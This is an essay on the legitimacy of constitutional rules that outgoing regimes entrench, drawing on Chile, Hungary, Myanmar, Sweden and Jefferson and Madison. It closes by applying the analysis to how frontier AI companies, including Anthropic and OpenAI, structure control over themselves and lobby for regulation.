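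Using old states and effective legislatures as instruments works only if they do not protect former dictators directly, and they may well do so. A country with both is probably more used to orderly changes of government and less likely to harm former rulers. Albertus and Menaldo reply that personal strength does not explain the result, since Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines was powerful and still went into exile, while the weak B. J. Habibie of Indonesia kept his constitution and stayed safe. But those examples do not address whether a country's political habits protect former rulers. Albertus and Menaldo also report a statistical test that found no problem with the instruments. Such a test mainly checks whether the two instruments give similar estimates, so it can miss a fault that they share. The finding is best treated as a correlation that held up against a serious attempt to explain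 it away.

Some entries are odd. The list of outgoing autocrats who died violently includes Michael Collins, whom opponents of the treaty with Britain killed in an ambush during the Irish civil war. The one-year limit also excludes later punishments. South Korea's Chun Doo Hwan appears as unpunished, but a court convicted him in 1996, eight years after he left office. Kenan Evren, who led Turkey's coup of 1980, received a life sentence in 2014, after voters had repealed his immunity. In both cases the constitution may have delayed a trial without preventing it.

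### Negretto's objection and what recoding does

Gabriel Negretto objects that the year a country enacted its constitution does not show who shaped it. For example, Albertus and Menaldo put Peru and Turkey in the same category because each adopted a constitution under military rule shortly before returning to elections, Peru in 1979 and Turkey in 1982.

In Turkey the generals appointed the assembly that drafted the constitution and forbade criticism of the draft before the referendum. A yes vote also made Evren president for seven years. Peruvians, by contrast, elected their assembly. APRA, a party the army had kept out of power for decades, won the most seats, and Marxist parties won over a quarter. The constitution gave the vote to people who could not read, an unlikely choice for an elite afraid of losing power. The army still set the timetable and stayed in office until 1980, but its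 rivals wrote much of the constitution.

Albertus and Menaldo partly anticipated this kind of criticism. They accept that their categories are rough, but say they chose classification rules that make their hypotheses harder to confirm. For example, Portugal's 1976 constitution counts as democratic because the country adopted it in its first year of democracy. Yet it gave a council of officers the role of a constitutional court and barred amendments for at least five years. If such a constitution favours the old elite, calling it democratic makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

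That addresses the Portuguese kind of error but not the Peruvian kind, in which a constitution counts as autocratic even though elected opponents of the regime wrote much of it. Correcting such cases could change the results in either direction. Suppose ten democracies with autocratic constitutions spend an average of 10% of national income on social programmes, and ten others spend 13%. Moving two countries like Peru from the first group to the second would widen the gap from 3 percentage points to 3.3 if each spends 12%, but narrow it to 0.8 if each spends 6%.

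The punishment data allow a calculation with real cases. El Salvador in 1983 and Guatemala in 1985 also adopted constitutions written by elected assemblies under military-backed governments, though the Salvadoran left took no part in the election. The table's middle row moves these two and Peru to the democratic group. The bottom row combines the article's record of who was punished with the book's later coding of constitutions. The margins are rough 95% ranges for a comparison without controls.

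| Coding | Punished, autocratic constitution | Punished, no autocratic constitution | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 article | 5 of 54 (9%) | 14 of 59 (24%) | 14 ± 13 |
| The same, with Peru, El Salvador and Guatemala moved | 5 of 51 (10%) | 14 of 62 (23%) | 13 ± 13 |
| 2018 book | 11 of 74 (15%) | 8 of 39 (21%) | 6 ± 15 |

Moving three countries barely changes the gap, but the simple comparison then falls just short of the usual standard of significance. The authors' own recoding weakens the result much more. Six of the 14 punished leaders change groups, including Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, whom a firing squad shot in 1989, and Manuel Noriega of Panama, whom American troops captured. A model with controls might still show a difference under the book's coding, but the raw numbers no longer show a clear one.

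The 2014 coding may well be the better test of the theory. Ceaușescu's constitution was still formally in force after his death, but he had not written it to protect himself in a democracy, so its failure to do so is unsurprising. If so, the broad definition behind the 66% figure is the wrong one for judging whether exit constitutions work, and the two main findings rest on different definitions of an inherited constitution.

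In a later study of constitutions adopted since 1900 in countries with competitive elections, Negretto and Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) found that liberal democracy improved more where rival political elites had agreed on the text. They did not repeat Albertus and Menaldo's tests of taxes, spending or the fate of dictators. Their findings suggest that researchers should record who sat in the assembly and who could block its decisions, as well as the constitution's date.

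### Which dictatorships get to write the rules

In their 2018 book, Albertus and Menaldo also examine why some dictatorships leave power on their own terms. They follow 204 periods of authoritarian rule in 139 countries and treat democracy with an inherited constitution and democracy with a new one as competing outcomes. They expect an inherited constitution where the state is well established and the regime has a legislature to bargain in. They expect a new constitution after a revolution, a collapse in growth, or a currency or debt crisis, when the rulers have no time to negotiate. Argentina's generals left in 1983 after defaulting on foreign debt and losing the Falklands War, and they imposed no constitution on their successors.

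Governments are partly responsible for economic crises, so Albertus and Menaldo also use earthquakes, which no government causes. They weight each earthquake by its strength and the number of people living nearby. An earthquake can expose a regime's failures and push it to negotiate while it is still fairly strong. Albertus and Menaldo report that their statistics support the broad pattern, and they give Mexico as an example. In 1985 an earthquake killed thousands in the capital and the government responded badly. The following year it reformed the electoral law in the opposition's favour. But the ruling party did not lose the presidency until 2000, and much else happened in those fifteen years.

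### Replacement, and the case of Sweden

Democracies that do not replace an inherited constitution early seldom replace it at all. Only five of the 26 replacements in the book came after more than five years. Denmark, Colombia and Sweden had one each, and Uruguay had two. One of Uruguay's followed a coup by the elected president in 1933, so not all five were victories for the majority. Democracies can also amend an inherited constitution instead of replacing it. By Albertus and Menaldo's figures, about 15% of all years of democracy between 1950 and 2006 were spent under an autocratic constitution that the democracy had amended.

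Albertus and Menaldo think that a constitution protects the old elite partly by helping its members coordinate. A breach of the constitution alerts them all at once, and they may respond with a coup. This threat should weaken as members retire and die, so Albertus and Menaldo compare how often countries changed their constitutions before and after a former dictator's death. Such a correlation is hard to interpret because voters, parties and the economy also change over time. In Chile, the largest single reform came in 2005, while Pinochet was still alive.

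Sweden is the book's main example of a country that escaped such a constitution. It counts as a democracy from 1911, when nearly all men could first vote for the lower house. The conservative prime minister, Arvid Lindman, had accepted this in return for proportional representation, which guaranteed his side some seats however badly it did. He also kept an upper house chosen by local councils. Richer people had more votes in elections to those councils, up to 40 each.

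Albertus and Menaldo treat proportional representation as one way constitutions protect old elites. It protected Sweden's conservatives, who expected to lose, but Chile's junta rejected it because it feared helping the centre and the left. Proportional representation protects any minority, so its presence in a constitution is weak evidence of who was meant to benefit.

Parliament agreed in 1918 to replace the weighted votes in local elections with equal ones, under pressure from mass protests and the revolutions abroad at the end of the First World War. Women first voted for parliament in 1921. The Social Democrats led the government for most of the period from 1932 to 1976 and built one of the world's most generous welfare states. The book dates the end of the inherited constitution to 1974, when Sweden adopted a new one.

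By then most of the redistribution had already happened. Sweden's voters could tax the rich without a new constitution, because amendments more than fifty years earlier had removed the parts that gave wealthy people extra votes. Lindman's proportional representation survived all of these changes, and Sweden still uses it.

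## When binding successors can be justified

Sweden's conservatives wanted proportional representation because they expected to lose, yet few people would now call it illegitimate for that reason. Selfish and public-spirited framers alike can produce fair or oppressive rules, so whether successors should respect a rule they did not write is a separate question from why the framers wrote it.

The usual defence of such rules is that they are a form of self-binding. Set out step by step, it runs:

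1. A people may bind itself.
2. The authors of the rule and the successors who live under it are one people.
3. The rule guards against a weakness that the people can foresee in itself.
4. The rule is therefore legitimate.

### Whether the people did the binding

*A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) mentions a smoker who commits herself to paying her partner a small fee for every cigarette. Most people would say that this arrangement gives her more control over her life. Rousseau's view that it is absurd for a will to put itself in chains for the future, which Holmes cites at the start of his chapter, therefore seems too strict for a single person. The philosopher Samuel Freeman, whom Rothwell quotes, applies the idea of self-binding to a country, calling its constitution a "rational and shared precommitment among free and equal sovereign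 citizens".

A smoker who binds herself needs only her own consent, but the people who bind a country have to show that they acted for everyone else. As González-Ricoy explains, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman sets a demanding standard for this. In his theory, citizens bind themselves in periods when they are deeply involved in constitution-making, argue at length and reach wide agreement on fundamentals. Politicians must then respect the result in ordinary times, when the public mostly ignores them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin cited a 1986 poll in which 71% of British people believed that a bill of rights would improve their democracy, but he treated it only as a sign of what they might choose after an intense public debate.

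Chile's 1980 plebiscite and Myanmar's 2008 referendum both fall far short of this standard. Hungary in 2011 is a harder case because Fidesz had just won a landslide, but it adopted the Fundamental Law without opposition support. A people may well be entitled to bind itself, but an outgoing elite can seldom show that the people did so.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson wrote in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, dated 6 September 1789, that one generation has no right to bind another. He was the American minister in Paris at the time, and the French assembly was writing its constitution.

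Jefferson began from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but do not own it outright. He argued that when a man dies, his land returns to society, and his heir receives it only because society's laws say so. Nobody has a natural right to burden land with debts that outlive him, since he could then spend in one lifetime what the land would yield over several. A generation has no such right either, because a society has no more rights than its members have. The law can make an heir pay his father's debts, but Jefferson compared generations to independent nations, with no law above them to make one pay another's debts.

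Jefferson then worked out how long a generation's authority lasts. If everyone came of age at 21 on the same day and died together 34 years later, they could bind themselves for 34 years at age 21, 33 years at 22, and one year at 54. Real generations overlap, so he turned to the mortality table of the French naturalist Buffon. In a stable population with 23,994 births a year, 348,417 people would be over 21, and half of them would be dead within 18 years and eight months, which he rounded to 19 years. Because the adult population stays the same size, people who were too young to be consulted become the majority of adults at about the same time. He concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right".

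Jefferson expected the reply that later generations can repeal whatever they dislike. He thought this would be a good answer if majorities could always get their way fairly and without obstruction. But he argued that representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and every proposal meets checks, so a law that expires is easier to manage than one that must be repealed. A two-thirds rule deliberately adds another obstacle.

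### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790, that Jefferson's idea was great but hard to put into practice. He thought a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age. Factions would form around each renewal, and the country might be left without a government between constitutions. If ordinary laws lapsed too, so would most property rights. People would fight over what should replace them, and property would lose value as the date approached.

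Madison also disputed the principle. He argued that the living inherit land the dead have improved, and that the dead may attach conditions to those improvements. Some debts, such as those incurred to repel a conquest, benefit people not yet born. In his view, fairness requires only that the burdens on the living "do not exceed the advances made by" the dead.

Madison also argued that if each generation must expressly agree to the laws it lives under, then majority rule cannot bind newcomers, who never agreed that majorities should decide. Everyone who came of age would have to accept majority rule explicitly, or the society would have to pass every law again unanimously. He saw no way to avoid this except to assume that people silently accept established laws "where no positive dissent appears".

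Madison has the better argument about expiry, but his principles offer little support for entrenchment by an outgoing elite. He relied on tacit assent, yet Chile's elected presidents openly dissented by repeatedly trying to amend the military's protections. When 60% of a parliament votes to repeal a rule and the rule survives, the threshold keeps it in force, since the majority has plainly withdrawn any tacit assent. Madison also justified burdens on successors by the benefits they inherit, but it is hard to say what Hungarians received in 2011 in exchange for a two-thirds rule on basic taxes.

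Jefferson's limit would not have helped successors much either. It would have ended Chile's designated seats in 1999 instead of 2006, but Hungary's rules had not reached it when Tisza began to dismantle them after fifteen years, nor had Myanmar's constitution, which was thirteen years old at the time of the coup. People now live longer, so the same calculation would give a longer limit today.

Jefferson was also writing about one generation binding the next, whereas outgoing elites mostly bind their contemporaries. Pinochet was only three years older than Aylwin, the first president whom the permanent articles restrained. But they were on opposing sides, and Aylwin's side was no more a party to the 1980 rules than an unborn generation would have been. For an outgoing elite, then, the second step of the defence fails on the day the rule takes effect rather than 19 years later.

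### A change of mind is not a weakness

Even if the framers and their successors were one people, the rule would still have to protect that people from a foreseeable weakness, as the ropes protected Ulysses. Jeremy Waldron objects that a later majority may simply disagree with the framers. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, in which the philosopher Kis defends constitutional limits against Waldron, sets out the objection in detail. Ulysses knows that he will be out of his mind near the island, but a parliament that wants to raise taxes after twenty years of low ones is not out of its mind. Its members may have considered the same question as the framers, in equally good faith, and reached a different answer. That change of opinion is no reason to treat the earlier view as the people's real will and the later one as a lapse.

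Waldron adds that panics are short. A country worried about legislating in a panic could make parliament wait before it acts and still leave the decision to the majority. A permanent two-thirds rule is a strange remedy for panic, because it lets a minority block even a calm majority that has persisted for years.

He also doubts that judges resemble Ulysses' crew. The sailors had exact orders, but a constitution gives judges abstract phrases such as "human dignity". Judges have to decide what those phrases require, and they vote when they disagree.

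Kis accepts both of these differences between Ulysses and a country, but thinks Waldron's reasoning proves too much. Like judges, elected representatives are a tiny part of the population and follow their own judgment instead of exact orders. If that makes judicial review incompatible with self-government, then the parliaments Waldron wants to defend are incompatible with it too.

Kis therefore bases the case for limits on electoral competition, without assuming that anyone is irrational. A party may know that a popular belief about some minority is mistaken but go along with it because it honestly thinks its rivals would do more harm if they won. Citizens can foresee this, so even fair-minded ones may want to agree in advance that judges, who don't need votes, will hear the minority's complaint.

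This is a good argument for protecting people who are unlikely to win elections. An outgoing elite might try to use it, since it will soon be a minority itself. But Kis is defending a minority's claim to equal treatment, and Chile's commanders wanted powers that no other citizens had. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that officials are as public-spirited as citizens, which is in doubt when a defeated government writes the rules. Kis accepts that amendment may be difficult, but he requires that a "broad and enduring" coalition in the legislature be able to overrule the judges by changing the constitution. Myanmar's constitution would not meet even a generous version of this condition.

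### Rules that let a majority govern

Holmes defends constitutional limits without assuming that voters are weak. As Kis presents the argument, people cannot decide anything together until they have settled on a method for deciding. If the method can be changed at every vote, the losers can always demand a different one, and no decision is final. By making the method hard to change, framers enable later generations to act. St. John, reviewing Holmes's 1995 book *Passions and Constraint*, explains that Holmes values such restraints because a democracy has to limit its own authority to work properly.

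Guaranteeing elections is the clearest case for binding successors. In a passage reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek (2017), the economist James Buchanan argues that without this guarantee, a majority could take office, abolish elections and stay in power permanently. He remarks that even people who oppose other constitutional limits usually want this one. The argument applies almost as well to free speech and free assembly, because voters have little real choice if the opposition cannot make its case.

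Holmes also quotes Robert Jackson, an American Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1943 that a bill of rights was meant to "withdraw certain subjects from the vicissitudes of political controversy". Jackson's phrase covers much more than the argument about procedures, because framers could use it to withdraw any subject they liked, including the rate of income tax.

Waldron answers that settling a procedure is not precommitment, because a procedure does not rule out any particular decision in advance. This objection is mostly about the word "precommitment", since Holmes could drop the comparison with Ulysses and still be right that a democracy needs stable procedures.

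González-Ricoy separates political rights, such as general elections and a free press, from rights that have no necessary connection with the form of government, such as environmental or reproductive rights. This distinction helps show which rules the argument covers. Waldron had pointed out that a people could vote for a dictatorship without making dictatorship democratic. González-Ricoy agrees that the content of political rights and rules makes them democratic, whatever their origin. His example is Japan's electoral law after the Second World War, which was democratic despite its undemocratic origin. But he argues that a non-political right is democratic mainly because of how a country adopted it.

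Even an outgoing junta can leave behind a guarantee of free elections that is democratic in its content. If the junta also entrenches a tax rule, neither the rule's content nor its adoption is democratic.

González-Ricoy places a third group between these two, made up of rights that many people consider preconditions of democracy, such as schooling and freedom from arbitrary arrest. He warns that which rights belong in this group depends on how one defines democracy, and an elite can exploit that. Landowners may say that nobody votes freely without secure property, and trade unions may say the same about a minimum income.

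An argument for having some stable procedure also does not favour any particular one, so it could be used to defend Chile's two-seat districts or Myanmar's appointed seats. The table applies Holmes's reasoning to several kinds of protected rule.

| Protected rule | Support from Holmes's argument |
|---|---|
| Elections at regular intervals | Strong, since voters could not otherwise replace a government |
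| Free speech, press and assembly | Strong, since the opposition could not otherwise compete |
| An impartial body to count votes | Strong, provided that neither side controls it |
| Right to property | Partial: it stops a government from ruining its opponents, but this does not require a ban on land reform |
| Chile's two-seat districts | Weak: elections need some fixed formula, but a fairer one would do |
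| Myanmar's appointed seats | None, since they take decisions away from elected members |
| Hungary's two-thirds rule for basic taxes, until 2026 | None, since a parliament can govern with many different tax systems |

A protected economic policy may still be wise, for example because it reassures investors or keeps pensions affordable. But those are reasons to adopt the policy rather than to entrench it, and its supporters can put them to each new majority, as other parties have to.

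### The price of a handover

The bargaining defence, as reconstructed from the cases, is that the old rulers could stay in power and will leave only if they are safe, and that their departure benefits the country more than the guarantees they receive harm it. On this view, the successors should accept the guarantees and keep them, whether or not the people ever chose to bind themselves.

The case for giving an outgoing junta guarantees depends heavily on how real its threat to stay was. Suppose, using invented figures, that a junta would otherwise stay for eight more years and do 10 units of harm a year, while the guarantees do 3 units of harm a year for as long as they last. The deal prevents 80 units of harm, so the country gains if the guarantees end within about 26 years. If they last longer, it would have done better to wait the junta out. If there was an even chance that the junta would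 have had to leave at once anyway, the deal's expected benefit falls to 40 units, and the guarantees should end within about 13 years. The junta's leaders know best whether they could have stayed, and they have a strong reason to exaggerate.

Giving in to a threat may also be sensible without creating a duty to keep a promise made under it. Suppose a robber frees a man who promises to send him money later. Thomas Hobbes thought the man was bound to pay unless the civil law released him. John Locke thought promises extorted by force bound nobody, and modern contract law is much closer to Locke. A junta that took power in a coup is in the robber's position. Madison's principle about burdens and advances does not help the junta, because returning power it seized is not an advance.

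There are better reasons to keep the bargain than any debt to the old rulers. Breaking it may provoke the military to retake power, and civilians would suffer. It may also discourage dictators elsewhere from stepping down. Some of the people the guarantees protect, such as clerks and ordinary soldiers, threatened nobody. The politicians who negotiated the settlement also gave their word, as the Concertación's leaders did in 1989, and that is some reason to honor it even though their choices were limited. But they could not easily give it on behalf of the regime's victims, who lose the most from an amnesty.

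Several of these reasons weaken as the danger passes, as they did in Chile after about 1998. This favours guarantees with an end date, such as South Africa's guarantee of cabinet seats.

Outgoing rulers can fairly object to an early end date for their protections. *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article on why powerful people obey constitutions, points out that courts and other institutions do not fully explain why commitments last, because one must also explain why those in power leave the institutions alone. A retired general has to worry for the rest of his life that they won't. Turkish voters, for example, repealed Kenan Evren's immunity thirty years after his coup. A general whose protection will lapse in five years may decide to stay in office, or to stage another coup in the fourth year.

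Long protection can be justified against the particular thing an outgoing ruler fears. A general afraid of prison has a reason to ask for an amnesty, perhaps for life, but a much weaker reason to ask for a veto over taxes. But he may also believe, as Fearon and Francois's model suggests, that no amnesty is safe unless he keeps some power to defend it. Successors may then have to concede more than they could justify on any other ground, and they have good reason to take it back once they safely can.

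### Five questions about a durable rule

None of these writers proposes a test for particular rules. The five questions below are a new attempt at one, put together from their arguments and the cases:

- Does the rule restrain its authors while they hold power?
- Can they lift it alone?
- Who appoints the people who enforce it?
- Does it protect fair competition for power, or an outcome that its authors chose?
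- Does it expire?

A government has not bound itself if the rule starts only when it leaves office, or if it has the votes to repeal the rule once it becomes inconvenient. The appointment of enforcers matters because they interpret the rule, and partisan enforcers can make a fair text work like an unfair one. The distinction between competition and outcomes comes from Holmes's argument and is probably the most important of the five.

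An end date matters most for guarantees that a country accepted under threat, and for protected policies that people may reasonably change their minds about. It would be harmful in a rule that protects free elections, because a majority could let the rule lapse and then abolish elections. Because the value of an end date depends on the rule, the answers can't be added up into a score.

In a hypothetical country with a 100-member parliament, the governing party has 68 seats, and polls suggest it will win 35 at an election three months away. It adds a constitutional clause creating a nine-member board to draw electoral districts and settle disputes over results. The outgoing parliament elects all nine members by simple majority, and they start work the day after the election. They serve twelve years, then stay on until 67 members of parliament agree on successors. Changing the clause also takes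 67 votes.

The middle column below shows what is wrong with this election board, even though it seems like the kind of institution Holmes would want to protect. The right-hand column describes a fairer version.

| Question | The clause as written | A fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| Does it restrain its authors in power? | No, it starts after the election they expect to lose | Yes, the board settles disputes over the coming election |
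| Can they lift it alone? | Yes, until the election; afterwards their 35 seats can stop anyone else from lifting it | No, a change takes simple majorities in two successive parliaments |
| Who appoints the enforcers? | The governing party | Government and opposition choose four each, and those eight choose the ninth |
| Competition or outcome? | Competition in name, but loyal members could draw districts to suit one party | Competition, with districts of equal population |
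| Does it expire? | No, and 34 votes can keep the original members in place indefinitely | The board is permanent, but its members change with each parliament |

The fairer version still binds whoever wins, but a majority that wins two elections can change it, which answers most of Waldron's objection. No party can rewrite the rules of an election it is about to fight, so the procedure is stable enough for Holmes's argument.

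Suppose that the president controls the army and says he will cancel the election unless the opposition accepts the original board. The opposition may be right to accept. It would have a practical reason to respect the deal for as long as he could carry out the threat, but no reason to describe the board as the nation restraining itself. If he will concede only one point, the opposition should probably ask for the original members to leave after a single parliament, so that it has to fight only one election in districts drawn by the old governing party's appointees.

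## Durable rules written by frontier AI companies

The leaders of frontier AI companies mostly run growing businesses and expect to keep running them, so they are not an outgoing elite as Chile's junta was after it lost the 1988 plebiscite. The comparison with Chile or Hungary is only an analogy, and none of the commentators cited below makes it. But founders eventually leave, and a company can write rules now about who will control it afterwards. It can also lobby for laws that its future competitors will have to obey. The text of such a rule, like that of a constitutional clause, doesn't show why anyone wanted it.

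Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the best-documented case. It went public in November 2026, and American law required it to describe in a prospectus who would control the company.

### One share with half the votes

Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors, and the board hires the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has split these powers among five classes of share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one of the five is for sale.

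| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
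| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |

Class F consists of a single share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many Class A shares the company issues. Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a majority of the founders is usually enough, though some decisions need more. Four founders can therefore outvote everyone else, including the other three. If the founders have no majority, for example because one has left and the other six are evenly split, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders.

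The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's own holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, or about 11% for all seven. If they all vote the same way, they control about 61%.

The founders did not have this majority before. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus that Anthropic sent to the regulator and finds no founder share in the first, when control rested with the trust. A later draft added Class F. The founders were therefore gaining a power over shareholder votes that their holdings alone would not have given them, whereas Chile's junta was trying to keep some of the power it already had.

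The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, elects and removes four of the company's seven directors, so the founder share does not control the board. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The founder share and the ordinary shares together elect the other three directors, who include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president.

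If the trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the other three. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and has to act through the directors it chooses (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), found in early October that one of the trust's four seats was vacant, so the trust had lost its majority and the board was evenly divided between its directors and the others. Under the rules then in force, Dario Amodei could break a tie.

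### When the founders leave

A founder drops out of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. The share has no fixed end date, but if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes it back without payment 450 days later. This would happen about eighteen months after five of the seven founders had dropped out. The September draft described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* also counted the founders' successors.

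Once the founder share is gone, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, according to KSL in a Reuters report on the October filing. Each group will serve three years, so only one will face election in any year. American companies once used this arrangement, called a staggered board, to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large ones have since given it up.

The board's seven seats are split into staggered groups of two, two and three. A buyer who acquired every vote could therefore replace at most three directors in the first year and would need a second annual election to win a majority. But while the trust still holds its share, the buyer could never fill more than three seats, so the staggered board would matter most if the trust's power had ended.

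The staggered board comes closest of these provisions to binding successors. It takes effect only after most of the founders have left, so it will restrain later shareholders far more than the people who adopted it. The founder share, by contrast, strengthens its holders now and lapses after they leave.

The trust is the only part of the structure that could restrain the founders while they are in charge, so it matters who can end it. A law paper discussed by Fortune (2026) in June, before the founder share appeared, drew attention to investors' power to end the trust by supermajority vote. In October, loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees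 vote with them. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and those votes disappear when the founder share does.

### What Anthropic says the structure is for

Anthropic cites its mission as the reason for these rules. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good and the interests of people the company affects against the interests of its investors. In its prospectus, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns that it may make decisions that hurt the share price, and gives examples of business it has already turned down, such as models that generate images and video. Anthropic says its provisions for a time without the founders or the trust are meant to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

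This may well be sincere. A company that thinks its product could be catastrophic in the wrong hands has a reason to fear a takeover, and ordinary shareholders might punish it for delaying a profitable model. The same provisions would suit founders who just wanted to keep their jobs. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors.

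Critics mostly doubt that the checks will work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which he thinks could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that a decision to release a dangerous model must go to the board. thezvi thinks the trust looks sound for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

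Unlike Chileans in 1980, Anthropic's investors could choose whether to accept these terms. They could read about the founder share before buying, and could pay less for a share with a weak vote or buy something else. But their consent does not settle whether the arrangement is fair to everyone else, because if Anthropic is right about the dangers of its technology, most of the people at risk will never own a share in it.

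Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. By December the structure had been in force for only a few weeks, so the only evidence about it is the rules themselves, not how anyone has used them.

### OpenAI's board and SpaceX's chief executive

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had full legal authority to do. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over safety. Whatever the cause, the board's formal power was of little use once employees and investors refused to accept its decision.

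OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. A non-profit foundation now owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, a safety committee within the foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, worries that the prospect of profit may sway their judgment. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which partly addresses her concern.

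OpenAI has given an outsider, the attorney general, some power over it, as the doctor did with the Denver clinic. A company can do this because it operates inside a legal system, but outsiders can relent. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to ask for changes if its structure made a share sale difficult.

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, also sold shares to the public in 2026. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's offering, which concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads power among seven people. Founders can check one another, much as the members of Chile's junta did, but only while they disagree.

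### Rules their author can rewrite

Anthropic also has a document it calls a constitution, which is much easier to change than the share structure. Claude's constitution describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have, and the company uses it to train them. Anthropic published a revised version in January 2026.

A week later the political economist Andrew Hall, who studies constitutional design, argued in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that Anthropic's document was thoughtful and philosophically sophisticated but not a constitution. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. Hall calls this "enlightened absolutism, written down" and compares the company with Frederick the Great of Prussia, who favoured religious tolerance and abolished torture. Those policies depended only on Frederick's own views, which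 his successors did not have to share.

In the document, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. Hall objects that the company could retrain Claude to treat whatever Anthropic does as ethical. He says much the same of the documents that OpenAI and Google have written for their models, but gives OpenAI some credit for not calling its own a constitution.

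Hall draws three requirements from the history of constitutions:

- Several bodies must share power, as the consuls, senate and assemblies did in the Roman Republic.
- The people involved must have an incentive to obey. After 1688 England's kings needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, so breaking the bargain would have cost them their revenue.
- The rules must survive a change of leader.

As a first step, he proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety tests and internal discussions. The board or a petition by employees could delay the release of any model by 90 days for an independent review. A company afraid of falling behind could make its promise conditional on rivals accepting the same arrangement.

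Hall is right that a document does not restrain a company that can change it at will, but this does not mean Anthropic should make the text hard to change. Anthropic is trying to describe good values for a kind of system that nobody has built before, and it will probably get some of them wrong. A two-thirds rule would protect those mistakes as firmly as everything else. Hall mostly wants outsiders to be able to check the company, and they could do that even if the document stayed easy to revise.

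Anthropic's decision to drop a pledge in February 2026 shows how little a promise of this type may be worth to the people relying on it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had committed to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new version removed that commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

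The original pledge was much closer to real self-binding than anything in the share structure. Anthropic was restricting its own later conduct before it knew how much it would lose by pausing. But it could also undo the restriction on its own, because no one outside the company had a veto over the change, whereas the junta's members had vetoes over one another.

Anthropic was arguably right to change its mind. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get equally dangerous models from companies that care less about the danger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei publicly called for the whole industry to slow down, but thezvi finds in the prospectus that Anthropic will do little of this alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. The pledge failed for a reason Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023, when it already had competitors. A conditional promise like the one Hall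 suggests would have been a weaker commitment but might have lasted longer.

### Rules for everyone else

Companies also ask governments for rules, which can bind competitors and future legislatures. Altman told the United States Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules.

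The companies have wanted different rules. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the next month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That September Anthropic endorsed a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

The two main arguments for national rules are safety and uniformity. On safety, a dangerous model can harm people anywhere, and a developer that takes expensive precautions is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to take them. On uniformity, a model released in one state is available in all fifty, and conflicting requirements would raise costs without making anyone safer. Uniformity is a reason to have one standard but not a reason to make it strict or lenient, so a law that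 overrides state rules and replaces them with very little would still achieve it.

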